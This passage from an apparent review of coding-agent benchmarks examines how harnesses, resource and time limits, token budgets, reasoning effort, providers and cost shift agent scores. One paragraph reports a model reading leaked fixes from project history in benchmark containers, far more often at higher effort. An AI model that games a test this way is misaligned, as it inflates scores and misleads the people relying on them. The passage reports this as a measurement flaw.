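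- Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not significant.
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the same 45 tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, and between 19 and 23 in the other three.
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 76.5% in DeepSeek's harness on Claw-SWE-Bench, fourth out of seven. Hermes came first with 81.7%.
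- On the 274 general tasks in Harness-Bench, Codex ranked fifth or sixth out of seven harnesses for all three GPT-5.6 models. On the 26 tasks with images or other media, it ranked first or second.

Developers rarely disclose which harnesses they use in training, and they may use several, which would make a model less dependent on any one of them. A higher score in a native harness may also have other causes besides training. In the ARC-AGI-3 test of GPT-6 Astra, the higher-scoring harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls, which would help even a model that had not been trained with that harness.

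### The harness as a feedback controller

Zhang and colleagues offer a single theory for most of these effects. They compare the harness to a feedback controller, a device such as a thermostat that measures what a system is doing and corrects it.

At step t, the run has a state s_t, which includes the context and any stored memory. The harness selects part of it, c(s_t), to show the model. The model chooses an action from the probabilities π(a | c(s_t)), and the harness combines the result with the old state to produce s_{t+1}. On this view, recovery from errors over a long run depends on the harness, because the model sees only what the harness sends it. Zhang and colleagues define three properties of the controller:

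- **Stability** means that the expected distance to the goal, V, never increases from one step to the next: E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ V(s_t).
- **Context drift** is how far the content of the context has moved from where it started: δ_t = D_KL(p_t ‖ p_0). Here p_t is the distribution of numerical representations of the context at step t, and D_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
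- **Control lag** is the number of steps between detecting a problem and sending the model a correction: τ = t_c − t_d.

The theory describes the separate mechanisms in common terms. Shortening old results should reduce drift, a prompt after a cut-off should reduce lag, and self-checks should improve stability. To explain more than the mechanisms do by themselves, the theory would have to predict something new, and nobody has tested such a prediction yet. Zhang and colleagues measured pass rates but not drift, lag or stability. They also designed, but did not run, a test of how much the agent's results change when the retrieved context is shuffled and numbers in tool output are slightly altered.

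The definitions of stability and drift would be hard to use in any case. Measuring stability requires knowing how far an unfinished repair is from a correct one. Drift increases whenever the context changes, even when the agent finds the file it needs, so a successful run could have more drift than one that never gets started.

Lewis's experiment provides an indirect test of the role of feedback, because the treatment detects stalled work and responds to it. If feedback were the main reason for the gain, some of the gain should remain in a large context window. It disappeared on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that the treatment helped mostly by freeing space in the context window. FeatureBench, another coding benchmark, is a possible exception. Even in the largest window, the agent fixed an average of 30.7% of the required tests with the treatment and 23.9% without it.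 However, both configurations completed only five tasks, and the control used a later version of the code.

The theory's boldest claim, that the response to errors does not improve with a better model, fits poorly with the other evidence. The exit gate helped a 4-billion-parameter model but not a 9-billion-parameter one, and Claude Opus 5 did about as well without its editing tools. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, scores varied less between harnesses for models with higher average scores (a rank correlation of −0.76). A model can respond to an error message only if the harness passes it on, but a better model can make better use of the same message.

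## How much do time, token and machine limits move a score?

Two teams can run the same model in the same harness on the same tasks and still get scores that aren't comparable, because one team gives its agents more memory, time or tokens. In September 2025, the Terminal-Bench team asked the developers of OB-1, a leading agent, to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits (Terminal-Bench, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025). OB-1 ranked first again under the correct limits, but in some of the experiments below, different limits change the ranking.

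### Memory

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because the container crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was the way Anthropic's computers enforced memory limits. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation in advance and kills the container if it reaches a hard limit. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the recommended amount. If that amount is 2 GB, an agent that normally uses 1 GB but briefly needs 2.1 GB to install a package loses the whole run. If the guarantee stayed at 2 GB but the limit were 6 GB, the same agent would carry on. The service that runs containers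 for the public leaderboard allows such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. The crash rate fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

Raising resource limits to as much as three times the recommended amount changed the score so little that chance could easily explain it. Most of the runs that crashed were not heading for a correct solution anyway. Above three times, extra resources began to help agents solve tasks. Crashes fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, so more than half of that gain must have come from something other than avoided crashes. The score differed by 6 points between the strictest and loosest settings.

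The effect of a memory limit can depend on how a model approaches the task. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a kind of statistical model), some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, measured on 227 problems with ten runs each.

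Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a resource guarantee and a limit for every task, far enough apart to absorb spikes in use but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee meets this condition. However, noise depends on the number of runs, so an evaluator with few runs could justify almost any gap between the guarantee and the limit. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose the resources for version 4.0, and the study's author ran the calibration.

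Removing time limits as well as memory limits has a larger effect. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran each model five times on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness, with and without both limits. These are six of their models:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
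| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |

Each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±4 points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with the limits in place, but GPT-5.2 led by 8 points without them. The experiment can't show how much of this change came from the time limit and how much from the memory limit.

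### Time

When a benchmark has a time limit, the score depends partly on how fast the model's servers are. A model produces 180,000 tokens in an hour at 50 tokens per second, and twice as many at 100. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it has not measured the effect.

Harnesses differ in speed too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs had run out of time. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, mostly because Terminus 2 was slower. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

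A score also depends on how the grader treats unfinished runs. In an experiment on private coding tasks, Arjmandi (*Harness or Model?*, 2026) stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written by then. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had produced a passing patch even though the agent was still running.

Counting those runs as failures, as originally planned, would have reversed one of the study's comparisons. With Claude Opus 4.8, an open-source harness called deepagents passed 80 runs and Anthropic's native harness passed 78. Eleven of the deepagents passes had reached the time limit, compared with none for the native harness. Under the stricter rule, deepagents would have had 69 passes, nine fewer than the native harness. Neither gap is large for 80 tasks with two runs each.

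Benchmarks differ in how they score runs that reach the time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, records a run that exceeds its limit as a timeout even if the agent has left a submission. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops runs after five hours and grades the files the agent has left. Only 3.8% of its runs reached that limit, and they averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others. The results varied by harness. Stopped runs in Codex CLI scored almost as well as finished ones (35.1 against 36.8), while those in Terminus scored zero. Agents in some harnesses may save usable work as they go, which could explain the difference, but these averages come from few runs.

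Grading the unfinished work makes sense for testing whether an agent can produce correct code. Someone who wants to leave an agent alone and collect a finished result also needs to know how often it stops by itself, so benchmarks should report that rate separately from the score.

### Steps and tokens

Limits on steps or tokens don't depend on server speed. But a step can be a one-word command or a long program, and the number of steps changes with the model's settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting. These took an average of 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning turned off. A 20-step limit would probably stop many of the runs without reasoning, even though the tasks are easy for the model.

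Token budgets are easier to compare, and a single long run can show what would have happened under smaller ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The score at budget t is then

S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs).

Suppose five runs each have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.5, 2 and 6 million tokens, and two fail. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 10 million. Researchers usually plot the score against the budget on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling of the budget covers the same distance.

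If the curve is still rising at the limit, some of the runs that were stopped would probably have succeeded with more tokens, and the score understates what the agent can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the limit, L, as

g = (S(L) − S(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

If g is the number of percentage points a score gains for each tenfold increase in token budget, a score that rises from 57% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million has g ≈ 10. A score with g below 1 is treated as nearly flat.

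The number of runs that hit the limit is a poorer guide to how much the limit affects a score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Yet its score barely rose as it used more of its token budget, which suggests that the extra tokens weren't bringing it closer to a solution.

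The method assumes that an agent starts a long run in the same way as a short one, but an agent that knows its limit might pace itself differently. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, tested this by changing the time limit stated in the instructions. Agents worked for longer when they had more time. But on the two tasks examined, half-length runs scored about the same as full-length runs did at their halfway point, so the shorter limit didn't make agents more focused on those tasks.

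### How much larger token budgets help

McFadyen and colleagues work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from 2025 and early 2026 with far larger budgets than published evaluations typically use. The table gives the average gain over the upper end of that typical range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget | Gain, points |
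|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The coding gains look small because those evaluations already allow a lot of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a tenfold increase from only 1 million tokens raised performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and one correct answer counted as success. Accepting any correct answer, rather than scoring only the first submission, added about 10 points on Terminal-Bench, so the scores are not comparable with ordinary pass rates.

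The strongest evidence that larger token budgets raise scores comes from cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, and agents solved about 8% of tasks only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated multi-step attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. METR's results suggest that these gains may not extend to all software tasks.

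A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that doubling the time a task takes a person multiplies the tokens an agent needs by about 1.6 to 2. Time horizons therefore depend on the budget. For the leading models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

The growth rate changed too, because a token limit holds back newer models more than older ones. With the larger token budget, AISI's trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper, which shortened the doubling time by more than a third.

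Even so, AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for some measurements, because without it the latest models pass too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. The low limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do.

### Reasoning effort

Higher reasoning effort does not always give higher accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025. For the Claude models, higher effort meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

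Newer models often gain more from higher effort settings. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, raising the effort setting from low to the highest level increased Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 26.3 percentage points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5.

Sun and colleagues found a case where a higher effort setting did not raise the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next setting up. At the higher setting, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed, a difference well within what chance would produce with one run per task. The increase in cost was much clearer. On tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the highest effort tested cost 2.5 times as much as low effort.

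Reasoning effort can also change how an agent gets its answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro containers included project history that could reveal the fix, and Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. At the highest effort, it solved 77.3% of tasks in those containers, but 59.1% after the researchers removed the history and restricted the network. Some of the improvement at higher effort may therefore come from copying the fix more often.

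### Model providers and software versions

The same open model can score differently depending on which company provides it. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran open models from 2025 through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, keeping everything else the same. Scores differed between providers for every model, and newer models tended to have more problems.

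In Epoch AI's tests, some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. Others refused requests because of rate limits, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case, the effort setting never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Epoch AI counted errors that remained after three retries as failures, though it normally avoids doing so in its published results. Excluding those errors would make the differences between providers smaller. But an agent may call a model hundreds of times in one run, so even a rare cut-off can affect its score more than it would on a test of single questions.

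The software between the harness and the model can matter as much. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through a standard one. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model under the same name without notice, and that services that pass requests to several providers may supply versions with differently rounded weights. A model's name and a date are not always enough to repeat a run, so a report of the run should also give the provider, the interface and the software versions.

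### Why score and cost belong together

A single score hides how performance changes with the budget. Here are two invented agents:

| Budget per run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 35% |
| $3 | 56% | 56% |
| $10 | 58% | 74% |

A would lead by 15 points on a leaderboard with a $1 limit, but B would lead by 16 if the limit were $10. If every run used its full budget, A would cost $2 per solved task at the lower limit, and B would cost about $13.50 at the higher one. A company with thousands of simple repairs might prefer A. Someone checking whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack would need B's score at $10, and probably at higher limits too.

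In *CoworkerBench*, the cost per passing run ranged from $0.38 for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $14.67 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a higher score. On BOTS v1, a test of security investigations, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek agents used.

The cost per success also helps evaluators choose a budget. It is the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. AISI found that on difficult tasks this figure first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, then rises as failing runs use the extra tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying useful work, but it may be too small to show the best an agent can do.

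Prices change quickly, so a dollar figure needs a token count beside it. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would have changed its place in a cost comparison even if the model stayed the same.

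## How large is the harness effect when the model is held fixed?

Switching harnesses while keeping the same model usually changes the score by less than 10 points. A few pairings of model and harness show gaps of 20 to 40 points, and people tend to cite those. Costs vary more than scores, and one harness can cost several times as much as another with the same model and a similar score.

### Studies with large gaps

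The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was an early large comparison, with models from 2025. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Most benchmarks had a harness written specially for them. On three, the team also tried a "generalist" harness, not tailored to any benchmark. They had to discard one of these comparisons because data leaked into the special harness for the airline part of τ-bench. The other two used CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers, and a small subset of SWE-bench Verified.

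*The Harness Effect* (2026), a blog post, reports that Claude Opus scored 42% on CORE-Bench in one harness and 78% in Claude Code. Faulty grading could have distorted both figures. Dan and colleagues cite a case study of CORE-Bench by Nadgir and colleagues, which argues that a benchmark's flaws often surface only once agents are strong enough to reach them. If a grader rejects the same share of correct answers from each harness, the harness with more correct answers loses more points, so the true gap could be wider than 36 points.

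Harness-Bench covers the widest range of models. On its general tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was below 10 points for every model except Qwen3.8-27B, where it was 39.2. These are gaps in average scores, which include partial credit. The share of tasks on which an agent met every requirement varied more between harnesses. With GLM-5.3, Yao and colleagues found that OpenCode and Codex differed by 13.5 points on that measure but by only 1.7 in average score.

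*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix several languages. Scripts graded each result from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses.

The main PolyWorkBench score, labelled "Pass@1", is the best of three runs, not their average. A second score takes the best of the three grades on each task. For GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, both scores are 0.815, so the other two runs almost never scored higher than the best run on any task. In OpenClaw, the same model has a main score of 0.794 and a second score of 0.917. Three independent runs seem unlikely to produce the matching scores in Claude Code, and the benchmark may not have collected repeats in the same way for every harness. The gap between harnesses for Opus 4.8 is 0.225 on the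 main score and 0.141 on the second.

The most extreme claim comes from Braintrust (2026), a company that sells evaluation software. It analysed 1,781 agent logs and reports that changing the harness alone could move the success rate from 12% to 92%, with almost no effect on token cost. Both findings conflict with nearly all the controlled studies. Braintrust sorted logs that others had collected, so the harnesses may not have faced equally hard tasks.

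Two other large spreads have shrunk. Liu and Han quote spreads of 23.8 points across six harnesses on Harness-Bench and 27.4 points across five on Claw-SWE-Bench. In what appears to be a later version of Harness-Bench, seven harnesses' average scores over all models and tasks range from 59.7 to 66.3, a spread of 6.6 points. In the current version of Claw-SWE-Bench, the scores of seven properly connected harnesses span about 10 points with one model. Changes to the tasks and models may account for some of the decrease.

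### Studies with small gaps

Most comparisons run each pairing of model and harness once, so they can't distinguish a harness effect from rerun variation. Liu and Han reran their set-ups to separate the two. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically flipped 13% of results, the same share as rerunning the same set-up, while switching model flipped 26%. The files a model edited were also about as similar between two runs in different harnesses as between two runs in the same one.

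On the other 445 tasks, eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

One of their results shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

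There were two notable exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points, as described earlier. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This 14-point lead probably overstates the real difference, because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

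In February 2026, METR tested whether its simple harnesses were limiting models' performance. It compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5. Triframe is METR's more elaborate harness. Before every step, one helper agent suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

METR recalculated the time horizons on thousands of random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything the native harness did worse. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling its budget from 8 to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

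This doesn't show that the harnesses are equal, because time horizons are imprecise. METR had also matched each model with whichever of METR's two harnesses seemed to suit it better. Because the native harnesses were built for working with people, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, even though there was no user to respond.

Arjmandi used private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its native harness than in the open-source deepagents, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in its own. The 95% intervals extend to about 10 points, so the study rules out only large differences. A third of the tasks were ones on which the two native agents had got different results in a screening round, so the set isn't representative.

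Dan and colleagues ran three open models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling, which did poorly in Pi. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%, and most of the rest was variation between runs.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compared three models in Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's native harness, on research tasks that last 2 to 12 hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's best score in three runs differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores differed a little more. Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.055 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code, mainly because its results were more consistent. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness.

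Several less detailed accounts agree. HarnessTax, a study by UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and the company Arena, tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. Dickson's *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (2026) reports that the study used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three runs per task, and that pass rates moved by only a few points. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that on 100 tasks, a harness with only a shell was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, in which five harnesses running the same model scored within 4.9 points of each other, mostly in single runs.

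### The results side by side

In the table, a score of 1 equals 100 points. "Score gap" is the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses, and "cost ratio" is the cost of the most expensive harness divided by the cost of the cheapest.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per task | Score gap, points | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, general tasks | 10 | 7 | 274 | 1 | 5.0–9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for one | 2.8, over all models and tasks |
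| Li and colleagues, PolyWorkBench | 8 | 4 | 67 | best of 3 | 0.9–22.5 | – |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 7 | 3 | 45 | 1–3 | up to 14 | 1.1–4.0 |
| Liu and Han, other tasks | 4 | 3 | 445 | 1–2 | 2–9 | 1.03 for one model |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 1 | 2 and 8 | about 40, in tokens |
| Arjmandi | 2 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1.25 for both | 1.2–1.6 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 642 | 1 | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 | 2 for Kimi K3, in tokens |
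| Li and colleagues, *Beyond Final Scores* | 3 | 3 | 36 | 3 | 1.9 for GPT-5.5, 5.5 for Kimi | – |
| HarnessTax, according to Dickson | 7 | 3 | 60 | 3 | a few points | up to 5 |

Six of these studies give a score for every pairing of model and harness. Counting Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, they cover 29 combinations of study and model. In 25 of them, the best and worst harnesses score less than 10 points apart, and the median gap is about 6 points. The four larger gaps all come from Harness-Bench and PolyWorkBench.

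The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, because one reports the largest gap it found and the other an average or a typical case. Someone choosing a harness for a particular model needs to know about the exceptions, which an average over models does not show.

### Differences in cost

Both vendors and academics have found these cost gaps. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* describes 27,280 runs across 22 harnesses, five models and 62 tasks. The most expensive harness cost 1.8 times as much per task as the cheapest with one model and 5.0 times as much with another, and each model had a different best-value harness. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, reports a range of $0.35 to $0.70 per solved task.

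PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean developer forum post summarizing the Berkeley study, says the study's largest cost difference was fivefold. In *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*, Fuentes Leone (2026) gives the example of Claude Fable 5, which passed about 97% of tasks in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi.

Liu and Han's results on the 45 hardest tasks show that the most expensive harness changes with the model:

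| Model | Most expensive | Cheapest | Cost ratio per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | OpenCode | 3.2, then 4.0 when rerun |
| HY4-Preview | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | 1.7, then 2.0 when rerun |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode | Claude Code | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | the other two, about equal | 1.1 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, but chance could explain that difference.

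The number of tokens a run uses depends on how much fixed text the harness sends with every call, how much of the history it keeps, and how many calls it makes. Over 100 calls, Claude Code's fixed text adds up to 1.66 million tokens, about 20 times mini-SWE-agent's 80,000. But mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because it made 141 calls per run, compared with Claude Code's 104, and its history grew with each call.

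The price also depends on how much the harness uses the cache. In Liu and Han's runs, a token that the provider had already processed cost 29% of the normal price with GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Harbor-Index*, a benchmark from the Terminal-Bench team, found that open models run through Claude Code on the service OpenRouter got few cache hits and cost far more than in Terminus 2.

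In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, which used only Kimi K3, cached tokens typically made up 88% of the input in Codex and 68% in Claude Code. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the average input token costs 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1 ≈ 0.21 of the full price in Codex and 0.39 in Claude Code. The same number of input tokens would therefore cost almost twice as much in Claude Code.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and Han, ran 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Token use nearly doubled over those releases, but the score did not improve significantly.

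Some of the most dramatic cost figures are probably errors of measurement. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their figures for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus are 28,142 tokens per solved task, a 48% pass rate on 50 tasks, and 18 turns per run. That works out at

28,142 × 24 / (50 × 18) ≈ 750 tokens per turn.

An agent that resends its prompt and history with every call could hardly use so few tokens. Goose also reports its tokens through a different field from the other two harnesses, and that field may omit most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible cause but consider the ratio robust. On Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose (331,000 versus 249,000), and Goose cost slightly more.

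The same doubt applies to a pair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 results that Vats and Golev quote. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness with 256.9 million input tokens and 57.8% in another with 3.9 million. The 3.9 million tokens average only about 44,000 for each of the 89 tasks.

Arjmandi found a mistake of this kind in the first version of his own study. Some harnesses include cached tokens in their input count and others list them separately, but his software applied one convention to all of them. This overstated the cost of deepagents by a factor of roughly 5 to 8 in some runs. In the corrected figures, deepagents costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the native harness with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage record, the true ratio for Opus could be from 0.7 to 2.3.

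FrontierHarness Eval's cost figures are hard to reconcile. The median cost per task ranges from $1.05 to $18.34, but the median cost per *successful* task ranges from $0.06 to $0.29. At least half of the runs succeeded in every configuration, so both sets of figures could be right only if costs were extremely uneven. The two sets may not measure the same thing, so the 17-fold range in cost per task is weak evidence.

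### Why the score gaps differ between studies

**Single runs and the number of harnesses.** Rerun variation makes identical harnesses look different, and the gap between best and worst grows as a study adds harnesses. If two runs disagree on a share f of n tasks, the standard deviation of one run's score is about

√(f / 2n).

The gap between the best and worst of three identical harnesses would then average 1.69 standard deviations, and with seven harnesses it would average 2.70. With Liu and Han's value of 13% for f, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points in Vats and Golev's study, which found gaps of 2 and 8 points. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, chance would produce a gap of about 4 points, probably less because partial credit reduces the variation.

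Chance can therefore account for everything Vats and Golev found, and for up to about half of the typical gap on Harness-Bench. One weak harness, Nanobot, accounts for much of the rest. It was the worst harness for six of the ten models, and without it the gaps for five of those six fall to between 2.6 and 4.0 points. Neither chance nor Nanobot can explain the 39.2-point gap for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored lowest in Goose.

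Some of the gaps are also of little practical use. Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by no more than 0.14.

**Weak connections to the benchmark** are the explanation with the clearest experimental support. On Claw-SWE-Bench, a better adapter raised one harness's score by 52 points, as described earlier. Careful teams also find smaller faults. METR had to regrade some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of their task containers before Pi and OpenCode would install. In 13 of their runs, the grader crashed because the agent had built a component with a different version of Node.js.

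Studies that looked for such faults and fixed them mostly found small gaps. A gap of 30 points should therefore prompt a check of the logs before anyone attributes it to the harness, although these studies don't prove that large gaps come from faults. Yao and colleagues checked, and traced the Qwen failures to tool use and error recovery. The harness effect is real in this case, because a user running Qwen in Goose would meet the same problems.

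**Unequal budgets** usually explain little of the harness effect where someone has tested them directly. METR's fourfold token budget made no real difference. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode as much time as Claude Code on the hardest tasks, the timeouts disappeared but the number of passes changed by only one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, extra time closed most of the gap between Codex CLI and Terminus 2. Budgets matter when many runs hit the limit. PolyWorkBench stops every run after 30 minutes, which could affect a slow harness.

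Lewis found that a different way of managing context produced large gains when the context window was small and almost none when it was large. The small window explains his result but not the other large gaps. Harness-Bench, for example, starts to compact the history only at 200,000 tokens.

The evidence does not fit well with the idea that harnesses affect older models more. METR found no clear harness effect in the 2025 models it tested, while one of the largest gaps belongs to Claude Opus 4.8, the top scorer on PolyWorkBench. There is somewhat better support for the idea that harnesses affect weaker models more. On Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, even without Qwen3.8-27B (a rank correlation of −0.67). In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the weakest of the three models had the largest gap.

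This is partly because a model that passes 97% of tasks has little room to vary, which applies to Fable 5 in HarnessTax and to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in SWE-Bench Pro V2. But GLM-5.3 also solved 43 or 44 of the 51 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2's Hard subset in every harness, so its stability doesn't come only from easy tasks. Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of them, depending on the harness.

**The kind of task.** The small gaps are mostly on code repair tasks, and the large ones are on office work, images and reproducing research. Most code repairs need only a shell, which every coding harness has. Other work may depend more on tools that only some harnesses provide. On the 26 Harness-Bench tasks with images or other media, the gaps between harnesses range from 14.3 to 44.6 points. By the same estimate as before, chance would produce a gap of about 14 points on so few tasks, so most of these gaps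 are too large to be noise.

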